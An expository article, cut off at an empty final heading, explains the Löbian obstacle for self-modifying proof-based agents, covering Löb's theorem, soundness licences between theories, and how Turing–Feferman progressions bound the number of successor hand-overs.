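# Why trust in successors needs a descending rather than an ascending chain of theories

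## What an agent must prove before it hands over to a successor

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about agents that take an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that it serves their goal. Such an agent may be able to build another agent, or rewrite its own program, and leave this successor to pursue the goal. It must first prove that everything the successor might do serves the goal. The most natural proof includes a step that the agent cannot take when its successor reasons from the same axioms. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955.

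Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated this version of the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves and so create a repeating pattern. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. MIRI was interested in the problem because if an AI is going to rewrite itself many times, the people who start it will want some assurance that the last version still has the goal of the first. The difficulty itself is purely logical, though, and doesn't depend on the details of AI.

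### Theories and what they can prove about proofs

A theory is a set of axioms that a computer program could list, together with everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. The theories here all contain basic arithmetic. The standard one is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms state how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave, and include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number has it, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because each formula gets its own instance of induction, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. Logicians who build sequences of theories start from a base theory T, which is usually PA.

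A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent theory can still prove something false.

PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel's coding lets it express claims about what an agent can prove. The coding assigns each symbol a number, then uses elementary number theory to turn a formula, and then a whole proof, into a single number. Whether the number n codes a proof of the statement φ in a theory S can be checked mechanically, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check. So there is an arithmetical statement, Prov(φ), which is true exactly when some number codes a proof of φ in S. With it, an agent that can reason about numbers can also reason about another agent's proofs.

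Prov(φ) has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a computation can settle whether P(n) holds for any given n. Logicians call statements of this form Σ1, and they call statements of the form "for every number n, P(n)" Π1. A true Σ1 statement is always provable, even in theories much weaker than PA, because the computation for an n that works can be written out as a proof. A true Π1 statement may not be provable, because no finite computation covers every n. If S proves φ, then Prov(φ) is a true Σ1 statement, so S also proves Prov(φ).

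Soundness would allow the reverse step, from "φ is provable" to "φ is true". No single sentence of arithmetic expresses the soundness of S, because by Alfred Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that expressing soundness takes a schema. For every formula φ, the schema for S contains the statement "for every number x, if φ(x) is provable in S, then φ(x)". Logicians call this schema uniform reflection.

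### The 2013 model and the parent's argument

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if it has found a proof, in its theory, that the action will either achieve the goal or leave the default outcome in place. The second possibility matters because a successor may fail to find anything useful to do. The parent can rarely prove that its successor will succeed, but the rule requires only a proof that the successor will do no damage.

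A made-up example shows how the rule works. The task is to set two registers, which are storage cells in a computer, to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The right numbers are 2 and 6. An agent earns 20 dollars for writing them, earns nothing for leaving the registers untouched, and loses 1,000 dollars for writing a wrong pair. A successor that wrote a wrong pair one time in fifty, and the right pair otherwise, would lose money on average. Suppose that the parent does not know the answer but could build a successor that searches faster.

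(With numbers this small the successor could just multiply before it writes, and nobody would need to reason about proofs at all. The registers stand in for goals that no quick calculation can settle, such as that a machine never does a certain thing, where the successor has only its proofs to go on.)

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* explains how an agent proves things about its own actions. The agent is a computer program, and "the agent takes action a" is the arithmetical statement that this program halts and returns a. The program therefore has to refer to its own source code, which it can do by quining, a standard programming trick.

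The "if" in the rule is the logician's conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false, so any conditional about an action the agent does not take is true. This can make an agent that compares its options choose badly. In an example from Vladimir Slepnev, an agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it takes. It might prove that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 1, and therefore take the 5. The conditional about 10 is then true only because the agent never took 10. Fallenstein points out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids this particular problem because it doesn't compare options. It needs a conditional only about the action it takes.

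Let the parent reason in a theory S and the successor in a theory S′, and let Right(x, y) be the arithmetical statement that x + y = 8 and x · y = 12. The simplest successor for the register task writes a pair (x, y) only after finding a proof of Right(x, y) in S′. To build it, the parent must prove in S that the outcome will be 20 dollars or nothing. The parent argues as follows, for all numbers x and y at once.

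1. If the successor writes x and y, it has first found a proof of Right(x, y) in S′. The parent learns this by reading the successor's program, in which the instruction to write sits behind a proof checker.
2. If the successor has found such a proof, then such a proof exists, so Right(x, y) is provable in S′.
3. If Right(x, y) is provable in S′, then Right(x, y). This is the soundness step.
4. So if the successor writes x and y, the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, and the payoff is 20 dollars.
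5. If the successor writes nothing, the registers stay as they were and the payoff is 0.
6. Whatever the successor does, then, the outcome is the goal or the default.

The parent's rule requires the last line. A parent can fill in most of the argument if it has an accurate description of how the successor's program works and what happens to the registers. Only the soundness step is about the reliability of a theory. It is an instance of the soundness schema for S′, and the parent has to prove it in S. If the parent proves in S that whatever the successor proves about the goal is true, that proof is a licence, because it allows the parent to build the successor.

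The same division appears when the details of the agent change. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, make the argument for an agent that keeps a fallback plan and departs from it only if it can prove that another action does at least as well. They need three assumptions. Two are about the environment, namely that the action installs the new program and that the new fallback plan is no worse than the old one. The third is that the parent's theory proves the soundness schema of the successor's theory.

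If the parent could foresee that the successor would write 2 and 6, it could check the sum and the product itself and would need no licence. But it would then have already solved the problem, and the successor would have nothing to add. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the general point the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the parent has to reason about the successor's actions in the abstract, as actions that passed a certain test, which is why the lines above are about every x and y rather than 2 and 6.

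The soundness step looks harmless to a human designer, who presumably chose PA for the agent believing that what PA proves is true. An agent that reasons in PA ought to be able to rely on the same belief when it considers a successor that also reasons in PA.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory S containing enough arithmetic cannot prove the whole of its own soundness schema. The theorem states that S cannot prove its own consistency, which is the arithmetical statement that 0 = 1 is not provable in S. One instance of the soundness schema is "if 0 = 1 is provable in S, then 0 = 1". If S proved this instance, then, since S refutes 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in S, contradicting the theorem.

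The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. Because PA does not prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA creates no contradiction. But the enlarged theory proves the false statement that some natural number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

A parent cares about statements like Right(x, y) and has no interest in whether its successor's theory proves 0 = 1. But S cannot prove the soundness schema even for just the statements the parent cares about, unless S already proves those statements. By Löb's theorem, if S proves "if φ is provable in S, then φ", then S proves φ.

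In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

Löb's proof is based on an old trick with a self-referring sentence, which the Open Logic Project, an open textbook of logic, presents as a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that X is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. This proves "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists", which is X. So X is true, and Santa Claus exists. In ordinary language this is a paradox, and one can blame it on careless use of the word "true". Löb replaces "true" with "provable in S", and the argument becomes a valid proof.

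It uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and its extensions.

- (A) If S proves φ, then S proves Prov(φ). This is the point about true Σ1 statements from above.
- (B) S proves that if both "φ → χ" and φ are provable, then χ is provable. The reason is that one can join the two proofs and add one line.
- (C) S proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)). In other words, S can carry out the reasoning behind (A) for itself.

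It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any arithmetical property, the lemma gives a sentence that S proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Here it gives a sentence L for which S proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ). L is the counterpart of the Santa Claus sentence, with φ in place of the claim about Santa Claus.

Assume that S proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then S proves each of the following lines.

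1. L → (Prov(L) → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)), by (A).
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), by (B).
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), by (B) again.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by (C).
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov(L) → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, by the other half of the equivalence, since line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
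9. Prov(L), by (A).
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption "if φ is provable, then φ" only at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false, and adding the assumption to them is enough to prove φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The result is awkward because the belief it blocks can be correct. Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* observes, yet PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it also proves φ.

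### Why a shared theory fails

Suppose the parent and successor both reason in the same consistent theory S. The soundness step requires S to prove, for every x and y, that if S proves Right(x, y), then Right(x, y) holds.

The numbers 3 and 5 have the sum 8, but their product is 15 rather than 12, so Right(3, 5) is false, and S proves that it is false. By Löb's theorem, S proves "if Right(3, 5) is provable in S, then Right(3, 5)" only if S also proves Right(3, 5), which would make S inconsistent. So the parent cannot complete the soundness step even for 3 and 5. It cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that 3 times 5 is 12, write the two numbers and lose 1,000 dollars. No such proof exists if S is consistent, but a parent reasoning in S cannot establish that S is consistent.

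The step works for 2 and 6 because S proves Right(2, 6) directly, but this doesn't help if the successor is supposed to find the pair. The parent could also limit the length of the successor's proofs and check every possible proof up to that length, but then it would have done the successor's search itself.

A consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, so an agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory if approval requires proving that theory sound. This is called the Löbian obstacle. It applies even if the agent keeps its axioms, goal and rule of action, and only replaces a slow search routine with a faster one.

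Adding the missing soundness schema as an axiom would make the parent's theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma allows a theory to include the soundness schema for itself among its axioms, as Fallenstein and Soares note, but the theory then proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Because an inconsistent theory proves everything, a parent with such axioms could license any successor, including one that writes 3 and 5.

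### What the model is for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use this agent to expose a difficulty in how an agent could approve its successors, not to describe a real AI, and none of the people who worked on it propose to build it. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein calls it a "toy model" and does not expect a realistic AI to prove that its actions will turn out well, since any practical system will be uncertain about a great deal and will have to use probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares also write that it is "not a realistic assumption" that agents reason about their environment through formal logic.

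Proof is still worth studying, partly because formal logic handles a successor's source code well, unlike the physical world. Fallenstein also argues that if an AI is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites, the risk at each one has to be tiny. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give it a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion rewrites, but nobody can confirm a figure like that by running trials of a system that does not exist yet. Machine-checked proof is the only method Fallenstein knows of that gives this kind of confidence. The hope is that some part of a realistic system would still reason in a way close enough to proof for the obstacle to matter. MIRI similarly argued in 2015 that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proof was the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

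It is less clear how widely the lesson applies. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper granted that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem brings anyone closer to a safe AI, but defended the work because problems defined clearly enough to work on are rare. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) treats the proof-based setting as the historical starting point of the subject. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with the remark that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, but adds that Armstrong gave no positive result on that basis. Demski then sketches some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

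When an agent that acts on proofs argues for building a successor, the soundness step requires only that the parent's theory S prove the soundness schema of the successor's theory S′. The two theories need not be the same, so the parent can give its successor a suitably weaker one, such as a theory from lower in the ascending progressions of Turing and Feferman. Each successor then has less to pass on than its parent had.

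## Testing which theories can license which

A parent gives its successor a full licence when the parent's theory S proves the whole soundness schema of the successor's theory S′. The licence is full because the schema covers every formula of arithmetic, including those irrelevant to the goal. S must then be stronger than S′.

### Why a full licence only leads down

Suppose that S′ proves some statement φ.

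1. A computer could check the proof, so "φ is provable in S′" is a true Σ1 statement, and S proves it.
2. S also proves "if φ is provable in S′, then φ", because this is an instance of the schema.
3. So S proves φ.

Every theorem of S′ is therefore a theorem of S. The parent could turn any proof its successor finds into a proof of its own by adding these few steps. The successor may search much faster, but it can't settle a question the parent's axioms leave open.

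S also proves that S′ is consistent, using the instance of the schema for 0 = 1. If S is consistent, then S′ is too, since S would otherwise prove the same contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, S′ then cannot prove its own consistency, so S proves strictly more. For example, PA together with the soundness schema for PA is stronger than PA, and an agent that uses the stronger theory can license a successor that uses PA.

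*Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) calls this kind of extension philosophically appealing because someone who accepts a theory can naturally go on to accept its soundness. A mathematician who does this moves up to a stronger theory, but an agent that builds a successor has to move down, because it can only vouch for theories weaker than its own.

A theory therefore can't fully license an equal or stronger theory, or an incomparable one, where each proves something the other doesn't. The continuum hypothesis gives an example of incomparable theories. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, neither proves nor refutes it. Adding the hypothesis to ZFC gives one theory, and adding its negation gives another, but both prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic.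 A full licence would require the parent's theory to prove more arithmetic than the successor's, so neither can fully license the other.

An agent cannot always license a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA + θ, where θ is the axiom "PA is consistent", is stronger than PA, but an agent that uses it cannot fully license a successor that uses PA. A full licence would require PA + θ to prove the soundness schema for PA. One instance of the schema is that if PA proves "not θ", then θ is false. Since θ is an axiom, PA + θ could then prove that PA does not prove "not θ". This is equivalent to the consistency of PA + θ, so PA + θ would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do.

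The argument works for any θ in the language of arithmetic, and for any finite number of added axioms, because their conjunction is a single axiom. So if both theories use only the language of arithmetic, the parent needs infinitely many axioms beyond its successor's.

A licence also depends on how the successor's program lists its axioms. A program could list the axioms of PA and, between them, check the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for one that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If it finds one, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. If ZFC is consistent, this program lists the axioms of PA and nothing else. A parent that uses PA plus the soundness schema for PA still can't license this program, because it would first have to prove that ZFC is consistent. Joel David Hamkins's *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2025) credits Solomon Feferman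 with observing that different descriptions of the same theory can give consistency statements that are not equivalent. A parent therefore needs a successor whose code it can recognise as listing a theory that it trusts.

### Why no circle of theories works

A parent agent might want its successor to keep the old program as a backup in case something goes wrong. By the parent's own standard, the successor would need a licence for the parent's theory before restoring that program. With full licences in both directions, each theory would prove strictly more than the other, which is impossible. A longer circle of licences fails too, because each step leads to a theory that proves strictly less.

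*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that circles fail even if each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Suppose that S proves S′ consistent and S′ proves S consistent. Then S can prove its own consistency as follows. If S were inconsistent, a finite computation would show it, so S′ would prove that S is inconsistent. But S′ also proves that S is consistent, so S′ would itself be inconsistent, which S has already ruled out. S must therefore be consistent. But S can't prove this if it is in fact consistent, so two agents with different theories can't get around the Löbian obstacle by vouching for each other.

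### Three meanings of strength

So far "stronger" has meant proving more theorems. Logicians also compare theories by the consistency statements they prove and by their proof-theoretic ordinals. Walsh (2022) writes in *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* that notions of strength typically agree on theories that occur naturally in mathematics, but that one can construct theories on which they disagree. Successors might well use constructed theories, so it matters which kind of strength decreases when one theory licenses another.

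Hamkins defines S′ as at or below S in consistency strength if a fixed base theory, such as PA, proves that S′ is consistent if S is. Two theories have equal consistency strength if each is at or below the other, as with the two extensions of ZFC above. A full licence rules out equal strength, because S then proves that S′ is consistent, and Hamkins shows that this puts S′ strictly below S. Suppose the base theory also proved the converse, that S is consistent if S′ is. Then the base theory plus the axiom "S′ is consistent" would prove that S is consistent. But S includes the base theory and proves the added axiom, so the base theory plus that axiom would prove its own consistency.

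Proof-theoretic ordinals measure something different. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-orderings, which are arrangements in which you can't keep moving to earlier items for ever. The natural numbers in their usual order form a well-ordering of length ω. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd numbers gives a longer well-ordering of the same numbers.

A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is the least upper bound of the lengths of the computable orderings that it can prove to be well-orderings. Gerhard Gentzen showed that this ordinal is ε₀ for PA with an added symbol for an arbitrary set of numbers, which lets it express that an ordering is a well-ordering. ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

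This measure misses a great deal. According to Beklemishev and Pakhomov's *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), PA and PA plus "ZF is consistent" have the same ordinal, although the second theory has far greater consistency strength. (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice.) An ordering due to Georg Kreisel shows how a theory can become stronger without its ordinal rising. It keeps the natural numbers in their usual order up to the first one that codes a contradiction in ZF, if there is one, and reverses all the numbers after that, which creates an infinite descending sequence. A theory can prove that this is a well-ordering only if it can prove that ZF is consistent, which PA plus "ZF is consistent" can do and PA can't. But if ZF is consistent, the ordering is just 0, 1, 2 and so on, with length ω, and PA can already prove that much longer orderings are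 well-orderings.

Adding true statements of arithmetic to a theory never raises its proof-theoretic ordinal, by a general theorem also credited to Kreisel. The soundness schema for PA consists entirely of such statements, so PA plus this schema has the same ordinal as PA. A parent can therefore fully license a successor whose theory has the same ordinal as its own. This is the only one of the three meanings that allows equal strength.

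But it remains possible only under this definition of the ordinal. One could instead measure a theory by how long an ordering it can carry out induction along, for arithmetical statements. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) sketches a proof, essentially due to Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, that for certain theories with full induction, the soundness schema is equivalent to induction along an ordering of length ε₀. The same equivalence holds for PA, which can carry out this induction for each length below ε₀ but not for ε₀ itself. By this measure, the parent is stronger. However, this measure depends on how one writes the ordinals down, as Kreisel's ordering illustrates. Logicians can recognise natural notations, but Beklemishev and Pakhomov say that there is no general definition of them.

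The ordinals must also fall if the licence covers statements about all sets of numbers. "This ordering is a well-ordering" is such a statement, because it says that every non-empty set of items has a first item. If S proves that S′ is right about all such statements, S can take every computable ordering that S′ proves to be a well-ordering and lay them end to end. S then proves that the combined ordering is a well-ordering at least as long as the ordinal of S′. Adding one more item at the end makes it longer, so S has the greater ordinal. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) prove in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that no line of such licences can continue forever among theories whose own theorems of this kind are true. An agent whose goals concern only numbers doesn't need a licence this broad, so their theorem doesn't settle how long its line of successors can be.

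### Licensing ZFC for a limited goal

A parent can license a theory that is stronger than its own in some respects if the goal is simple enough. Suppose the parent uses PA plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent" and wants its successor to use ZFC. The goal is that a machine never opens a certain valve. If a computation can check whether the valve is shut at any given step, this goal is a Π1 statement of the form "for every number n, P(n)".

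The parent can prove that every Π1 statement provable in ZFC is true:

1. Suppose that ZFC proves "for every n, P(n)", but that P fails for some number n.
2. A finite computation shows that P(n) fails, and ZFC can reproduce the computation. So ZFC proves that P(n) is false.
3. ZFC also proves P(n), because this follows from the general statement.
4. So ZFC is inconsistent, which contradicts the parent's extra axiom.

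In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein uses the same argument to show that a parent can trust a successor's Π1 theorems once it has proved the successor's theory consistent. Conversely, a parent that trusts those theorems can prove the theory consistent, because "0 = 1" is a Π1 statement. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a similar equivalence for a narrower class of "for every" statements, in a theory of arithmetic far weaker than PA.

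In the register task, a computation can check whether any two numbers satisfy "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12". If ZFC proved that 3 and 5 do, ZFC would be inconsistent, since it also proves that 3 times 5 is 15. So this parent can conclude that its ZFC successor will either write a correct pair or leave the registers alone, whereas a parent using PA could not rule out a wrong pair from a successor that also used PA.

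ZFC is still much stronger than the parent's theory in other ways. It can define the set of natural numbers, prove that PA's axioms are true of it, and so prove every instance of the soundness schema for PA. The parent can't prove that schema, because its theory is PA plus a single axiom. In particular, it can't rule out that PA proves "ZFC is inconsistent" even though ZFC is consistent. So this parent can license a ZFC successor for Π1 goals but can't give a full licence even to a PA successor.

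ZFC also has a much larger proof-theoretic ordinal than the parent. The parent's ordinal is still ε₀, because its extra axiom is a true arithmetical statement if ZFC is consistent. Nobody has calculated ZFC's ordinal. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that the methods for calculating these ordinals had not yet reached full second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is much weaker than ZFC.

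The successor still has no Π1 theorem that the parent lacks. If ZFC proves a Π1 statement, the parent can prove that this proof exists, and the limited licence then lets it infer the statement. For example, ZFC proves Fermat's last theorem, the Π1 statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, so PA plus "ZFC is consistent" proves it too. The parent also proves that ZFC is consistent, a Π1 statement that ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. So the argument for full licences applies again, but only to the statements that the limited licence covers. The successor must be weaker than its parent on Π1 statements, though it can be stronger on others.

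The limited licence guarantees nothing about a goal such as "the machine will at some time deliver the parcel", because a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 statements, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does. Sequences of successors built on limited licences therefore suit only certain goals.

Each licence, full or limited, leads to a theory that proves strictly less of what the licence covers. That alone doesn't show that a line of successors must end, since positive fractions can keep decreasing for ever, unlike positive whole numbers. Łełyk and Walsh point out that Gödel's theorem rules out circles of consistency proofs but not every endless descent. How long a line of successors can last depends on which theories the agents use.

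## Trying the ascending progressions of Turing and Feferman

A long line of successors needs a sequence of theories in which each one proves the next one sound. Logicians were building such theories long before anyone asked about agents, by starting from a theory such as PA and repeatedly adding the assumption that everything accepted so far is sound. Turing (1938) began this work in his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, and Feferman (1962) took it much further in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*. Both wanted to go from weaker theories to stronger ones, while a line of agents would use the same theories in the opposite order, from stronger to weaker.

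### Building the progression

Let U_0 be PA. U_1 is U_0 plus the soundness schema for U_0, U_2 is U_1 plus the soundness schema for U_1, and so on. Each theory proves strictly more than the one before it. If everything PA proves is true, then the soundness schema for PA is also true, so U_1 is sound. The same reasoning applies to U_2 and every later theory.

This sequence has no last member, but it can be continued. Let U_ω be the theory that has all the axioms of U_0, U_1, U_2 and so on. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so each theorem of U_ω is a theorem of some U_n. But a program can list the axioms of U_ω, so U_ω has its own soundness schema, which none of the U_n proves. Adding that schema gives U_ω+1.

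The subscripts are ordinals, which number the stages of the construction. They begin 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, later ω·3, and, after all the finite multiples of ω, ω². The ordinal ω+1 comes immediately after ω, but ordinals such as ω and ω·2 have no immediate predecessor, and logicians call them limits. The theory at a limit stage combines the axioms of all the earlier theories and adds nothing new. The construction can continue as long as a program can compute the ordering of the stages, because otherwise no program could list the axioms.

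Turing's own version starts from the system of *Principia Mathematica* instead of PA, and each step adds, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if φ is provable, then φ". Later accounts often simplify the step. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) and the essay *Truth and Turing* both describe a progression that adds only the statement that the previous theory is consistent. Feferman's step is the strongest of the three because its soundness schema also covers formulas with a variable, for every number at once, which makes a great difference to what the progression can prove.

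### Turing's theorem

Turing wanted to "avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem". No program can list axioms that prove all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, but a family of theories, one for each ordinal, might together prove all the truths. A mathematician would then need insight only to recognise that an expression names an ordinal, and every other step would be mechanical. Turing also thought of grading theorems by "depth", according to how large an ordinal their proofs require.

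The family proves every true Π1 statement by stage ω+1. But the theorem relies on there being many programs that list the axioms of the theory at stage ω, and on the next theory depending on which program one picks.

Suppose the statement is that a certain machine never opens a valve, which is true but which PA can't prove. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, gives a simple form of Turing's construction, using consistency statements. A program first lists the axioms of PA. Then, for t = 0, 1, 2, ..., it simulates the machine for t steps. If the valve has stayed shut, the program adds the axiom that theory number t in the progression is consistent. If the valve has opened, the program adds the axiom that F is consistent, where F is the theory the program itself lists. (The program can refer to F because it can refer to its own code.) PA can then prove the following.

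1. If the valve ever opens, F has an axiom stating that F is consistent.
2. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.
3. So if F is consistent, the valve never opens.

F occupies stage ω, and stage ω+1 adds that F is consistent. The theory at stage ω+1 therefore proves that the valve never opens.

Since the valve does stay shut, F has exactly the axioms it should have at stage ω. But checking this requires first finding out whether the valve stays shut, and anyone who knows that no longer needs the proof. Turing recognized this. The construction would prove Fermat's last theorem, if true, but only for someone who had in effect assumed it by accepting a certain expression as the name of an ordinal. Turing's thesis calls the completeness theorem "of no value" for this reason. He had hoped for large ordinals with simple names, and remarked that a similar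 theorem used small ordinals with complicated and artificial ones.

Franzén (2003) pointed out in *Re: Progressions of theories*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, that the infinitely many consistency axioms don't contribute to the proof. The construction goes up to ω+1 only because a limit stage is the first place where its rules leave any choice about how to list the axioms. A reply under the same heading objected that the axioms must play some role, because the proof depends on the consistency of a theory containing all of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* shows that they aren't needed. It is enough to list the axioms of PA with a program that would add 0 = 1 if the valve ever opened. The consistency of the theory listed this way already implies that the valve stays shut.

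### Feferman's theorem

Turing also hoped to reach the true Π2 statements, which have the form "for every x there is a y". Feferman showed that axioms of Turing's kind, which cover one sentence at a time, cannot do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement gives a short proof. Let T* be PA plus all true Π1 statements, a collection that no program can list. Suppose T* proves everything that a given stage of the progression proves, and take any sentence φ.

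- If the stage proves φ, then T* proves φ too, and "if φ is provable at this stage, then φ" follows.
- If the stage doesn't prove φ, then "φ is not provable at this stage" is a true Π1 statement and therefore an axiom of T*. The conditional follows because its first half is false.

So T* also proves all the axioms added at the next stage, and no theory in the progression proves anything that T* doesn't. T* does not prove every true Π2 statement, so the progression doesn't either.

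The proof breaks down for the full soundness schema. T* can still prove "if φ(x) is provable, then φ(x)" for each number x, in one of the two ways above. But the schema asserts this for all x in one statement, which T* may be unable to prove. Feferman found that with the full schema, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), given a suitable notation for the ordinal.

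Feferman's proof is notoriously hard. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler one, which makes it easier to see where the information comes from.

1. For any arithmetical statement φ, one can write a program that computes an ordering which is a well-ordering if φ is true and contains an infinite descent if φ is false.
2. PA plus the principle of induction along this ordering proves φ.
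3. Adding soundness schemas all the way along the ordering, and then one more, gives a theory that proves induction along it.

The resulting theory proves φ whether or not φ is true. If φ is false, the ordering isn't a well-ordering, and the theory is unsound. So one can trust the theory's proof of φ only after establishing that the ordering is a well-ordering, which is as hard as establishing φ.

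Pakhomov and colleagues also showed that, in Stephen Kleene's O, the usual system of ordinal notations, every true statement with 2n+1 alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for every", is provable by stage ω^(n+1)+1. For n = 0 this is Turing's ω+1. They regard the existence of such bounds as a negative result, because it means that the smallest ordinal at which a statement becomes provable isn't a good measure of the statement's strength. Turing's idea of depth had already run into a related problem. It makes sense only if all notations for the same ordinal lead to the same theorems, and Turing proved that, for almost any reasonable system of notations, a progression with this property can't be complete.

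In Kleene's system, each notation is a number, and a notation for a limit ordinal encodes a program that generates notations for smaller ordinals. No program can decide which numbers are genuine notations, and a number that only looks like one can lead to an inconsistent theory. One could try to avoid choosing among notations by fixing a single path through them in advance. Walsh notes that Feferman found paths along which the soundness schemas prove every arithmetical truth, but that such a path is far too complex for any program to follow. Feferman, too, stressed that the completeness results have limited significance for what anyone can come to know.

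*Transfinite Progressions* (Franzén 2004) distinguishes this work from a second approach, due mainly to Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev. They start with one well-behaved ordering and build a sequence of theories along it, rather than assigning a theory to every notation and then looking for a good path. Someone designing agents would have to do the same. The stages then correspond to definite programs, and nobody can hide the answer to a hard question in the notation. But a sequence built along a fixed computable ordering is no longer complete, because a single program can list everything that its theories prove.

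### Counting the hand-overs

Suppose the designers have fixed such an ordering and an agent uses U_α. The agent can fully license a successor that uses U_β for any β smaller than α, because the soundness schema for U_β is among its axioms or follows from them. It can't fully license a successor at its own stage or a higher one, because a fully licensed successor always uses a strictly weaker theory.

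An agent that uses U_7 can hand over to one that uses U_6, which can hand over to one that uses U_5, and so on down to U_0. That makes seven hand-overs, or fewer if some agent skips a stage. The agent that uses U_0 can't license any theory in the progression. It could hand over to an agent that uses a theory weaker than PA, such as PA with only finitely many of its induction axioms, but not to another agent that uses PA.

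An agent that starts at U_ω has no stage immediately below it, so it has to choose some finite n and hand over to U_n. After that, n more hand-overs are possible, so choosing ten billion allows ten billion and one in total. The agent can choose n as large as it likes, but its successors cannot extend the line beyond the limit set by that choice.

A line of agents that starts at U_ω·2 gets two choices. The first agent chooses m and hands over to U_ω+m, and m further hand-overs lead down to U_ω. The agent there chooses n and hands over to U_n, and the line ends after n more, for a total of m + n + 2 hand-overs. The second choice can use everything the agents have learned since the first, including how many more rewrites they are likely to want. Starting at U_ω² is more flexible still, because the first agent can decide how many such choices its successors will have.

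The line of agents ends after finitely many steps, however large the starting ordinal, because every hand-over leads to an earlier stage and the stages are well-ordered. A larger ordinal only lets the agents postpone the decision about when to stop.

A finite limit might not be very restrictive in practice. In Fallenstein's example, an AI that has to keep its goals through a billion rewrites needs a billion licences, and an agent at U_ω can provide for them in its first hand-over. The designers don't need much extra faith, since U_ω is sound if PA is. But some agent has to set a limit on all the rewrites that will ever follow, perhaps long before anyone knows how many will be useful, and the agents' theories become weaker as the line goes on.

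### What a hand-over loses

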